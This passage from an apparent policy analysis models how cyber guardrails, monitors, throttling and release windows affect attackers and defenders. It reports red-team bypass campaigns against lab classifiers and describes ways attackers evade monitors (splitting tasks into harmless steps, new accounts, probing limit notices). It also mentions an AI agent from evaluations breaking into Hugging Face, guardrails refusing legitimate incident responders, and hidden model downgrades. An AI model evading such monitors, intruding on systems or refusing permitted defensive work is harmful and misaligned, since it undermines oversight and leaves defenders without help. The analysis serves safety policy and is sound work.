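Repeated flags on one account are correlated, so they are weaker evidence of malice than independent flags would be. If 1 user in 10,000 were malicious, three independent flags with the error rates above would raise the chance of malice to 44%, and four would raise it to 94%. But a penetration tester sends requests that resemble an attack every working day, and the classifier will make the same mistake about them every time. Simply counting flags would therefore identify security professionals before it identified many criminals. OpenAI expected its monitor to flag important and valuable uses, which is one reason it set up Trusted Access for Cyber.

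OpenAI has published an unusually direct measurement of false alarms in security work. It tested the second stage of its monitor on examples that security experts had labelled.

| What the monitor read | Share of risky content it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

In OpenAI's test of its monitor, about three in five flagged prompts and three in four flagged answers did not belong in the risky categories. OpenAI had chosen difficult examples, including borderline cases and bypasses that had worked on an earlier version, so the error rates don't apply to everyday traffic. They also don't measure how often the monitor flags innocent people. OpenAI counted any flag on high-risk content as correct, even if the request came from one of the many honest defenders who do high-risk work.

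OpenAI warns that false alarms add to the reviewers' queue and can delay the discovery of a malicious user. A wider margin therefore stops more requests immediately but can slow the account monitoring that backs it up.

### How well the guardrails hold

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim that they are unbreakable. It promised to respond quickly if anyone published a universal bypass.

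The results before launch were roughly in line with that. Within a few hours, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a bypass for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes carry it through several steps of an automated attack, though not reliably through a long one. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known bypasses on single harmful requests, and none worked. The difference suggests that the classifiers are good at stopping known bypasses but less good at stopping new ones.

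A public competition tested a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Contestants found two bypasses, each for one of the simpler tasks, and no universal bypass. However, they couldn't automate their attempts through the API or go back to an earlier point after a block, as a real attacker might. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could go back. It completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards.

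OpenAI's monitor did worse in a comparable exercise. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to find universal bypasses and submitted 21, of which six worked completely and 14 partly. The UK institute took about ten hours to find another, which succeeded on 78% of test requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's guardrails are stronger, because the testers, tasks and rules were different, and OpenAI's campaign focused on one layer and used earlier models. OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups found universal bypasses sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none.

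That pattern means guardrails delay opportunistic adversaries much more than sophisticated ones. Sophisticated adversaries are also the most likely to have a substitute, so a lab can't count on guardrails when restricting access fails.

### Adding guardrails to the race

Landolt and colleagues did not model guardrails, but their rates allow a simple extension of the worked example. The extension still uses Mythos Preview as the new model and Opus 4.6 as the old one, because nobody has estimated the same rates for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

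Suppose the lab releases the new model to everyone at once, and its guardrails send 90% of an adversary's requests to the old model. The adversary's weekly chance of success at each step is then mostly the old model's:

Finding a flaw: 0.1 × 0.31 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.229

Writing an exploit: 0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.152

With guardrails, the average wait for an exploit is 1/0.229 + 1/0.152, or 10.9 one-week rounds, compared with 7.1 without them. A defender who faces no false alarms still needs 10.2 rounds to ship a patch, and so leads by 0.8 rounds, or between five and six days. The guardrails provide 84% of the delay that a defenders-first window would, and no defender has to wait for the model. But the defender would have no lead if the guardrails rejected less than about 78% of the adversary's requests.

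False alarms also reduce the lead, because they slow the defender. If guardrails wrongly send a third of a defender's requests to the old model, the defender's average time rises to 11.0 rounds, which eliminates the lead.

| Guardrails on the public version | Adversary's average time to an exploit | Unvetted defender's average time to a patch | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds | Adversary, by 3.1 |
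| 90% of the adversary's requests fall back, no false alarms | 10.9 | 10.2 | Defender, by 0.8 |
| The same, and a third of the defender's requests fall back | 10.9 | 11.0 | Level |
| The same as the second row, but all of the defender's searches for flaws fall back | 10.9 | 11.5 | Adversary, by 0.5 |
| 90% of exploit requests fall back, and searches for flaws are open to everyone | 9.8 | 10.2 | Adversary, by 0.4 |
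| Adversary has a lasting bypass, and a third of the defender's requests fall back | 7.1 | 11.0 | Adversary, by 3.9 |

The case where all searches for flaws are blocked matters because Anthropic counts these searches as ambiguous and aims to block them. In the example, the unvetted defender then loses the lead even if patching and testing go perfectly. Blocking only exploits is slightly better for that defender. But a vetted defender, who has the new model without these limits, takes 10.2 rounds in every row, and leads by 0.8 rounds if the adversary's searches are blocked but trails by 0.4 if they aren't. A lab that vets quickly and generously can therefore justify stricter public guardrails than a lab that vets only a few dozen organisations.

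Refusing a flagged request slows the defender more than answering it with the older model. If a third of the defender's weekly attempts failed, the average time would be 14.7 rounds instead of 11.0. Refusals wouldn't slow a competent adversary by nearly as much, since the adversary could open the older model in another window. The defender could do that too, but an automatic fallback saves the trouble.

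These calculations assume that each week is an independent draw in which the adversary has a 90% chance of being limited to the old model. Real classifiers are more consistent, so if a request gets through once, a similar one will probably get through again, and an adversary will keep using whatever works. An average of 90% could also mean that nine adversaries out of ten are always limited to the old model and the tenth never is. Their average time would be slightly longer, at 11.2 rounds, but users would be worse off if the tenth adversary sold the exploit to the rest.

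An adversary with a lasting bypass avoids the guardrails and is back to 7.1 rounds. If defenders still suffer false alarms, they are then further behind than with no guardrails. Searching for a bypass is worthwhile if the adversary expects to find one in less than 3.9 weeks, the difference between 10.9 rounds and 7.1. Anthropic expects the search to take several days, at least for the best attackers, which is much shorter.

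Whether the bypass lasts depends on the lab. An adversary who tries at random and succeeds one time in ten produces nine flagged requests for each success, which account monitoring can pick up. A reliable bypass produces few flags, so the lab may learn of it only from outside researchers or from the attack itself. Anthropic proposes to judge a bypass partly by how much it adds to what other tools can already do and how many different tasks it unlocks. Given the race, these seem the right things to look at first, because a bypass that only recovers what Opus 4.8 would have done anyway doesn't shorten the adversary's wait.

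The example probably makes guardrails look a little too good, because Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 rather than the weaker Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.8 was already public when Fable 5 came out, so the fallback didn't give adversaries anything new.

### When incident responders are refused

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack later turned out to have come from OpenAI's own evaluations. The response team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and to identify which passwords and keys were compromised.

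Hugging Face's team first tried to analyze the security incident with leading models through commercial interfaces. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked it because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team finished the work on Hugging Face's own servers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

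Fortune (2026) says only that the unusable model came from a leading US company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable, but Commey notes that Hugging Face did not name the providers. If Opus was among the models that refused, Fable 5's fallback to Opus would not have helped the investigation, because Opus had refused the same material.

This is a clear example of friction, but it is one incident as told by Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Commey points out that nobody ran the same analysis on the different models under matched conditions, so it is unknown how often the commercial models would have refused, how long an exemption would have taken, or how much GLM 5.2 contributed to the result. The incident also doesn't show that hosted models should have no guardrails, and Hugging Face recommended keeping them.

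SC Media quotes Hugging Face's advice that defenders have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that a team planning to rely on a commercial model should first test it on real malicious material. Both suggestions are sensible for organisations with suitable hardware and staff, such as Hugging Face, but a local hospital does not have much of either.

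A trusted-access programme solves the problem for a company that joined before the attack, but few victims will have time to apply during one. Commey proposes an emergency mode in which a provider lifts the limits for identified responders. The permission would apply to one case, responders would work in an isolated workspace, and the provider would keep tamper-evident logs and review them afterwards. An attacker might pose as a victim or steal a responder's login, so the provider would have to test the process against both. An emergency mode could also let the model read logs of the attack but block the more dangerous work of writing new exploits.

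A lab can't tell from one incident how much friction its guardrails cause in general. Commey lists both the chance that provider controls block legitimate defensive work and the time needed to get an override as still unmeasured. OpenAI's monitor results come from deliberately hard examples, Anthropic's 5% covers everyone, and security researchers' complaints about refusals don't include a count. Based on the worked example, a lab could ask vetted defenders to run a sample of their normal work through the public version and record what share of it falls back at each step, from finding a flaw to testing a patch. It would learn more if it also recorded how long each interruption lasted and whether the person gave up and used another company's model.

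### Why removable guardrails can still pay

A lab that publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on classifiers or account monitoring, only on trained refusals, which an expert can remove. Commey compares two releases of the same open weights, one with default guardrails and one with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries strip the guardrails and so do equally well with either release, which means the guardrails affect only other users.

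In a slightly rearranged form, the formula (Commey's Equation 28) is:

Gain from guardrails = (δm − βfd − b)/ρ + I

Here m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse, and δ is the share of it that guardrails deter. The next term is the yearly harm from friction, where d is the defenders' capability, f is the share of it that guardrails take away, and β is the harm prevented by each unit of that capability. The loss of other benefits, such as freedom to adapt the model, is b per year. Dividing by the discount rate ρ converts the yearly amounts into a total for all future years. I is the one-time lasting loss that guardrails avoid. Guardrails are worth having if the result is positive.

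Commey's illustrative inputs imply the following yearly amounts, if β is 1:

| Term | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse deterred each year | 0.62 × 0.62 | 0.384 |
| Defence lost to friction each year | 1 × 0.13 × 1.5 | 0.195 |
| Other benefits lost each year | 0.40 − 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Lasting loss avoided, once | 0.52 − 0.38 | 0.14 |

With ρ at 0.35, the gain is 0.129/0.35 + 0.14, or 0.51 units of welfare. Guardrails would remain worthwhile as long as they deterred at least a third of opportunistic misuse. They would stop being worthwhile if β were above about 1.9, because friction would then reduce protection too much, or if opportunistic misuse were only a little over half as harmful as Commey assumes, because there would be too little harm to prevent. None of these inputs is a measurement, so the formula is mainly useful for identifying what a lab would have to estimate.

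The most doubtful assumption is that δ stays the same forever. Once one expert strips the guardrails and publishes the result, a casual attacker can download the altered copy without any skill. At Commey's values, if defenders kept using the official version and bore its friction permanently, the guardrails would have to deter misuse at the original rate for about 2.2 years to be worthwhile. If defenders also switched to the altered copy, their friction would end when the deterrence did, and even one year of deterrence would leave a gain of about 0.25. But many companies and hospitals won't install an altered model from an unknown source, so the friction is likely to last longer for them than for attackers.

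## Slowing or weakening the model for some users

Guardrails control how the model handles individual requests, while throttling makes a user's work slower, worse or more expensive without stopping it. A lab might throttle an account that it suspects but can't prove is hostile. It might also throttle all users for a while because it doesn't yet know what the model can do.

A lab can throttle a model in six main ways. Fallback counts as one because a flagged user who gets an older model is in effect using a weaker product.

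| Form | What it costs an attacker | What it costs everyone else | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | The new model's advantage on flagged work | Worse answers for innocent people whom the classifier flags | Small, harmless-looking steps, or another account |
| Cap on tokens or run length | Long automated attacks, but few short tasks | Long coding jobs and scans of large codebases | Continuing the work in a new run |
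| Rate limit | Speed and scale | Heavy users, and teams that automate their work | Many accounts, or patience |
| Lower reasoning effort | Accuracy on hard steps | Accuracy on every hard problem, including those unrelated to security | More attempts |
| Higher price | Money, which well-funded groups have | Volunteers, and anyone with a lot of code to search | Another supplier, or someone else's account |
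| Training that reduces one ability | That ability, on every account at once | Defenders who need the same ability | Another supplier, or retraining if the weights are open |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. Lowering it reduces token use, so it probably works much like a token cap, except that it also makes short answers worse. An attacker can make up some of the loss by trying more often, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Maintainers often have no such automated check for whether a patch will break something for customers.

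Training a model to be worse at one ability is the only one of these methods that works when the lab doesn't host the model. It is also the least flexible, because everyone who uses those weights gets the weakened version. A lab that wants to give vetted defenders the full ability has to maintain a second model.

### What a token cap takes away

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' success on short, self-contained cyber tasks rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a token cap removes more of a new model's ability.

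A cap would have to be very tight to stop the strongest models on tasks like these, though. AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep its results comparable over time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time within that limit. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and always completed the sixth once AISI lifted the cap.

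A token cap affects long operations more. AISI also runs a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run and thinks performance would still improve with more. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. According to OpenAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours. A cap of 10 million tokens per run would therefore still allow most single tasks, but would probably interrupt many attempts at a complete intrusion.

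The same cap would also interrupt programmers. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on a software-engineering benchmark by about 25%. People with medical questions would hardly notice the cap, because every model AISI tested on a medical benchmark plateaued within the standard budget, as The Decoder reports. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Defenders also check their work this way when they test patches, so a cap meant to limit attackers could hinder them too.

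More tokens don't help indefinitely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, finds diminishing returns and eventually a plateau on general benchmarks. AISI's results also show diminishing returns, since each step along the token axis of its charts is a tenfold increase. But AISI tested cyber tasks directly, and performance on its long attacks seems to plateau only beyond 100 million tokens.

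A cap on each run is also easy to avoid. A user can save the results and start a new run from them, losing only the tokens needed to read them again. To prevent this, the lab has to limit what an account uses over a day or a week, which makes the cap a rate limit.

Labs already ration their models in this way for commercial reasons. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Plus and Go subscribers get 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours. That is nearly one message a minute, and a single message can start an agent on a long job, so limiting messages does little to slow an automated attack. Limiting tokens per account works better until the attacker opens more accounts. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are accurate, a well-organised group can get thousands of them.

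A lab can also limit large-scale use by restricting how users reach the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, paying customers could use it in OpenAI's own tools. The company held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, Fortune (2026) reported. With this limit, an attacker can still work by hand but can't easily go after hundreds of targets at once. Defenders who want to run the model automatically on every change to their code also have to wait for API access.

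### What a higher price can achieve

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated what a 100-million-token attack run costs with different models.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Progress on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | Further than GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
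| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | About $46 | Step 11 of 32 on average |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | About $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

AISI based these estimates on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so the real cost of computing may differ.

At $85 a run, price hardly deters anyone. Suppose a lab charged ten times as much for a model that completed the attack in six runs out of ten. An attacker would pay about $1,400 on average per complete intrusion, less than the $2,000 it would cost to hire an expert for 20 hours at $100 an hour. A real attack would take more runs, because real networks have defenders who watch for intruders and AISI's simulation does not. Even so, the price would have to be far higher to matter to a criminal group that expected a large ransom.

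Defenders would feel an increase in token prices much sooner than attackers, because they have to search all the code and so pay more, while an attacker can stop at the first useful flaw. At ten times the price, OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel would have cost $12 million. A lab can correct for this by giving vetted defenders credits, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but then the protection depends more on the vetting than on the price.

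Attackers can also avoid a surcharge by using the expensive model only for steps that a cheaper one can't do reliably. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. On long attacks, however, switching to a rival's model can mean a real loss of capability. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", a test of long attacks, on average within 100 million tokens, while the most cyber-capable US models reached 28.5. A higher price or a tighter cap can therefore hinder long attacks, but only to the extent that rivals' models are less capable.

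An attacker who steals the weights avoids the lab's prices and caps but still needs processors to run the model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if more of a model's performance comes from computing at the time of use, access to computing power matters more and possession of the weights somewhat less. For cyber operations that take 100 million tokens per attempt, the need for computing power gives a lab some leverage over small groups but not over states.

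### GPT-5.3-Codex and the fallback to GPT-5.2

OpenAI applied fallback to a large number of ordinary customers with GPT-5.3-Codex because it couldn't rule out that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity. Any logged-in user could try the model's security abilities, but people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep access to them.

Automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

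The older model, GPT-5.2, was weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex at long attacks in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI ran both models in simulated networks and counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Of the 11 scenarios given to both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 passed seven. GPT-5.2 did better on challenges from the security firm Irregular, succeeding in 80% of attempts at vulnerability research, against 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and in 100% of simulated network attacks, against 86%. Irregular seems to have run the two models with different software, which could explain the reversal. Even so, a lab should check that its fallback model is worse at the work it wants to prevent, since GPT-5.2 was worse in only one of these two sets of tests.

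OpenAI could reroute a single request to an older model, or every request from an account. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), repeated flags could lead to account-wide rerouting, which lasted until the user resolved the flags through trusted access or the restriction ended. During that time, a programmer whose questions about passwords had triggered the monitor would also get the older model for page layouts.

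Rerouting a whole account helps against attackers who split an operation into small steps that each look harmless, a risk that OpenAI calls under-studied. A monitor that judges each request separately will miss some of those steps, whereas rerouting the account sends them all to the weaker model. But an attacker can open another account, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may fail to recognise banned users who return under new identities. A legitimate developer is more likely to stay and accept the weaker model. OpenAI called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

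Complaints began within days. A customer in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of using false cybersecurity triggers to lock people out. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying user reported that the model became slower and felt different on 12 February. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The same thing happened again even though the user had verified their identity. Vaughan counts dozens of reports of false flags on the site where OpenAI publishes the Codex code. At least one other user attributed the problem to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed.

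These reports come only from people who noticed the problem and complained, so they can't show how common it was. OpenAI's "very small portion" doesn't show this either because, like Anthropic's 5% for Fable 5, it covers all users.

OpenAI planned to let businesses that build products on its API attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it could act against one person without cutting off the whole product. The penalty could also be harsher than fallback. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread, customers whose suspicious traffic exceeded set thresholds could temporarily lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex and would get an error message instead. OpenAI still describes similar thresholds in its API documentation for newer models.

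### Throttling in the worked example

The rates that Landolt and colleagues used show who would lose most from throttling. Suppose the lab releases Mythos Preview to everyone at once but throttles it so that each step succeeds only 60% as often. People can still use Opus 4.6 for any step where it is the better model.

| Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
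| Find a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.186 | Opus 4.6 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.156 | Throttled Mythos Preview |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.186 | Opus 4.6 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.222 | Opus 4.6 |

The adversary finds the flaw with Opus 4.6 and writes the exploit with the throttled model:

1/0.22 + 1/0.156 = 11.0 rounds

The defender does everything with Opus 4.6:

1/0.22 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.29 + 1 = 13.2 rounds

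That is the same as the defender's time under an embargo, so the new model doesn't help the defender, though it still helps the adversary a little.

This happens because Mythos Preview improved most at attack. Cutting a rate to 60% of its original value cancels any improvement smaller than 67%, and only exploit writing improved by more than that, at 86%. A model that improved most at patching would give the opposite result.

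| Share of its strength the new model keeps | Adversary's average time to an exploit | Defender's average time to ship a patch | Adversary's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds | 3.1 rounds |
| 80% | 8.8 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 10.0 | 13.2 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 11.0 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| 54% or less | 11.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 |

Mild throttling makes the defender's position worse, because it slows three of the defender's steps but only two of the adversary's. Throttling shortens the adversary's lead only when it cuts the new model to less than about 70% of its full strength. Below about 54%, further cuts have no effect, because Opus 4.6 is then better than the throttled model at every step and both sides can use it instead. At that point the lab has in effect embargoed the new model's cyber abilities.

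Throttling works much better if the lab can apply it only to the adversary. If the adversary is limited to 60% and a vetted defender has the full model, the defender is ready after 10.2 rounds and leads by 0.8 rounds. Guardrails that send 90% of an adversary's requests to the older model give the defender about the same lead. But if the monitor has flagged the defender's account and the adversary's is clean, the adversary leads by 6.1 rounds, about twice its lead with no throttling.

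A lab could avoid having to choose which users to restrict by training the model to write exploits no better than Opus 4.6 does, while leaving its other abilities alone. The adversary would then need 10.4 rounds and every defender 10.2. This is a good result for a measure that requires no vetting, but defenders would lead by only a day or two. If the training also reduced the success rate for testing patches from 0.37 to 0.34, that lead would disappear. The limit would also hinder defenders who write exploits to prove to a sceptical vendor that a flaw is real.

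The analysis above assumes that throttling slows every step in proportion, which no one has shown. A rate limit probably comes close. If users could make 60% as many attempts per week, each as good as before, the adversary would need 10.6 rounds instead of 11.0 and the defender would still need 13.2. Under a token cap, though, short tasks succeed as often as before, while tasks that need more tokens than the cap allows always fail. If searching a large codebase takes the most tokens, a cap slows both sides at the same step, but if testing a patch takes the most, the cap slows only the defender. A lab could measure the effect by running each step under the proposed limit before imposing it on customers.

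### Open and hidden throttling

When OpenAI described the rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex traffic, only the latest test version of its command-line tool showed users a notice about it. OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days. Until those arrived, customers could check the API logs to see which model had answered, but few people read logs unless they already suspect something. The rerouting was therefore hidden from many of the people it affected, apparently because the notices weren't ready.

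OpenAI has since become more open about it. For some GPT-5.6 requests, it tells users that extra safety checks can take time and that they can retry with a faster but less capable model, so they can choose between speed and quality. The delay matters more to a person waiting for a reply than to someone running an automated agent overnight, so it probably deters few serious attackers. Anthropic is similarly open in its apps about Fable 5's fallback.

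The main argument for hiding a limit is that a notice gives attackers feedback. Attackers learn from each notice that a particular wording triggered the monitor, and they can keep changing the request until the notices stop. An attacker who doesn't know they have been switched to a weaker model may waste days on it.

This advantage is unlikely to last against anyone careful. The Hacker News user noticed the change from the model's speed and feel, and later wrote that the difference was easy to spot. An attacker has even more reason to check, and could occasionally give the model a problem of known difficulty to test it. Hidden throttling would then mostly deceive honest users, who have no reason to run such checks.

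Some of those users could come to harm. Suppose a software company searches its code for eight weeks and finds nothing. At Mythos Preview's rate, the chance of missing a flaw for that long is about 5%. If the lab has secretly switched the company to Opus 4.6, the chance is about 14%. The company might ship the code because it believes it used the best available tool. It would have kept looking or hired a specialist if it had known about the switch.

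Hidden limits also make safety testing less reliable. Some of AISI's tasks show that a model can succeed with a large token budget where it fails with a smaller one. An outside evaluator whose account has a secret token cap would wrongly conclude that the model can't do such tasks, and governments and other labs might then rely on that result. A lab can tell its official evaluators about every limit, but independent researchers usually work through ordinary accounts.

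The loss of trust is harder to measure, but it is visible in the forum discussions. The OpenAI customer who complained about false triggers also suspected the company of secretly testing different models on its users. By June, Vaughan was advising Codex users on how to detect a silent downgrade of GPT-5.5. Once people know that a lab sometimes substitutes a weaker model without telling them, they can blame any bad answer on a substitution, and the lab will struggle to prove them wrong.

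A lab can tell users when it has slowed or weakened the model for them without revealing what triggered the limit, which preserves most of the benefit of secrecy. It would tell them which model answered, whether the limit applies to one request or the whole account, how long it lasts and how to appeal. It would not disclose which signals its monitor uses or where the thresholds are. Attackers would still learn something from each notice, but the lab can watch for accounts that repeatedly test what triggers a limit. A hidden limit may be reasonable for a short time on a single account under investigation, provided a person has reviewed the evidence first.

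A developer that tells users about throttling should also keep a complete internal record of it. Commey recommends separately measuring how much misuse a safeguard deters and how much legitimate work it obstructs. For throttling, that means recording each limited request, the model that handled it, and whether the user later turned out to be legitimate.

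## Planning for a series of releases

Landolt and colleagues modelled a single release, but labs now release new models before one window would end. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, then released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and version 5.1 on 1 September. Version 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gaps were nine, twelve and almost ten weeks, while the modelled window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks.

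A lab planning a series of releases has to decide what happens to a window that is still open when the next model arrives. It also has to allow for defenders who are still fixing the flaws that the previous model found.

### What overlapping windows cost

If a lab released a model to selected defenders every nine weeks, and each model had a 24-week window before public release, an average of 2.7 models (24/9) would be inside a window at any time. An adversary who relied on public models would be two or three models behind the defenders instead of one.

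The worked example gives a rough idea of the effect. This is illustrative arithmetic and not the solution to a repeated game, in which each side would also plan for models that don't exist yet. An adversary one model behind Mythos Preview has Opus 4.6 and needs 11.7 one-week rounds for an exploit. An adversary two models behind has Opus 4.5:

1/0.17 + 1/0.12 = 14.2 rounds

A defender with Mythos Preview still needs 10.2 rounds to ship a patch, so the defender's lead grows from 1.5 rounds to about four. But the lab now earns less than it could from several models. If it loses 0.05 units per round on each, its total loss per round rises from 0.05 to about 0.13 units.

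Withholding a second model is less worthwhile than withholding the first. Keeping the adversary on Opus 4.6 instead of Mythos Preview delays it by 4.6 rounds, and keeping it on Opus 4.5 adds only another 2.5. Over the 48 rounds of the release game, the lab loses 2.4 units for each model it withholds. Withholding the first improves defender welfare by up to 3.75 units. If the benefit were proportional to the delay, withholding the second would add about 2.1 units, which is less than the lab would lose.

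Proportionality is a crude assumption, and the answer could change if the older model had brought the larger improvement. The total cost may also differ from the sum of the costs for each model. Customers waiting for three successive models miss one combined improvement, which might cost less than missing three separate ones, or much more if it sends them to a rival.

### Ending each window when the next model arrives

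A lab could withhold only one model at a time by releasing each model to the public on the day that selected defenders get its successor. The public would then always be one model behind. But nine weeks is too short for most patches to reach users.

The next table uses the rates for Mythos Preview to track one flaw that a defender starts looking for on the first day of the window. The patch takes nine weeks to reach every machine after it ships.

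| Length of window | Models in a window, on average | Lab's delay cost per round | Chance that the patch has shipped by the end | Average share of machines with the patch by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 1 | 0.05 | 52% | 12% |
| 12 weeks | 1.3 | 0.07 | 75% | 32% |
| 18 weeks | 2 | 0.10 | 95% | 77% |
| 24 weeks | 2.7 | 0.13 | 99% | 95% |

After nine weeks, the defender has shipped a patch about half the time, but only one machine in eight has it. However, an adversary who starts from nothing with the newly public model still needs about seven weeks to produce an exploit, and by then about 65% of machines would have the patch. An adversary who had already found the flaw with the older model would be ready sooner.

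Given the table, it is hard to justify a window that just matches the release schedule, because how quickly a lab can train its next model has nothing to do with how quickly a hospital can install an update. If the lab wants a longer window without the mounting drawbacks, it has to find something less burdensome to withhold than the whole model.

### How Fable 5 split the Mythos Preview window

Fable 5 came out in June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, but its release did not end the window. The public got only the new model's abilities outside security and still had an older model for most security work, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported.

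In effect there were two windows. The one for general abilities lasted nine weeks. The one for cyber abilities was still open 31 weeks after Mythos Preview's announcement, because Fable 5.2 also blocks most security tasks, as Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. That window is already seven weeks longer than the one Landolt and colleagues calculated.

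Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing members as an upgrade to Mythos Preview, and its merged programme also covers future models, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). With a standing programme, the lab does not have to choose a new group of defenders every ten weeks.

When withholding periods overlap, a lab loses less if it splits each model and withholds only the cyber abilities. If security work accounted for a tenth of what a lab loses by withholding a model, withholding only the cyber abilities of 2.7 models would lose it about 0.013 units per round, roughly a quarter of the loss from withholding one whole model. The tenth is a guess, and guardrails that also interrupt ordinary programming would raise it. Even so, the estimate suggests how a lab that releases models this often can sustain a long cyber window.

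The cyber window restricts access less firmly than an embargo would, because an adversary who bypasses the guardrails gets the current model rather than the one from nine weeks earlier. Anthropic's public Opus models also keep improving, and had reached version 5.5 by the time Fable 5.2 came out. To measure how far behind the public is, a lab has to look at every model it sells, including those that never had a window.

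### The backlog that each model inherits

Each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, but it doesn't bring more maintainers with it. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck in cybersecurity was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models like Mythos Preview find. Patching capacity therefore links one window to the next:

Backlog at the next release = current backlog + new flaws − (fixes per week × weeks between releases)

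Suppose a new model comes out every nine weeks, each one reveals 1,000 new flaws in a group of products, and the products' maintainers can fix 60 a week. They fix 540 in nine weeks, so each release adds 460 to the backlog. After 27 weeks, 1,380 flaws are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue would wait 23 weeks before anyone worked on it, nearly the whole of a 24-week window. In practice, maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first, so those wait less and some minor ones may never be fixed.

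The public figures suggest that the real queue is growing. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. By 9 November it listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In about nine weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes.

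The number of fixes is doubtful, because Anthropic's own dashboard had listed 629 patches a week earlier. Anthropic had disclosed only about 5,000 of the findings by then, so much of the queue was probably still waiting for Anthropic to check it, not for a maintainer to fix it. Maintainers also check the findings after disclosure. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities.

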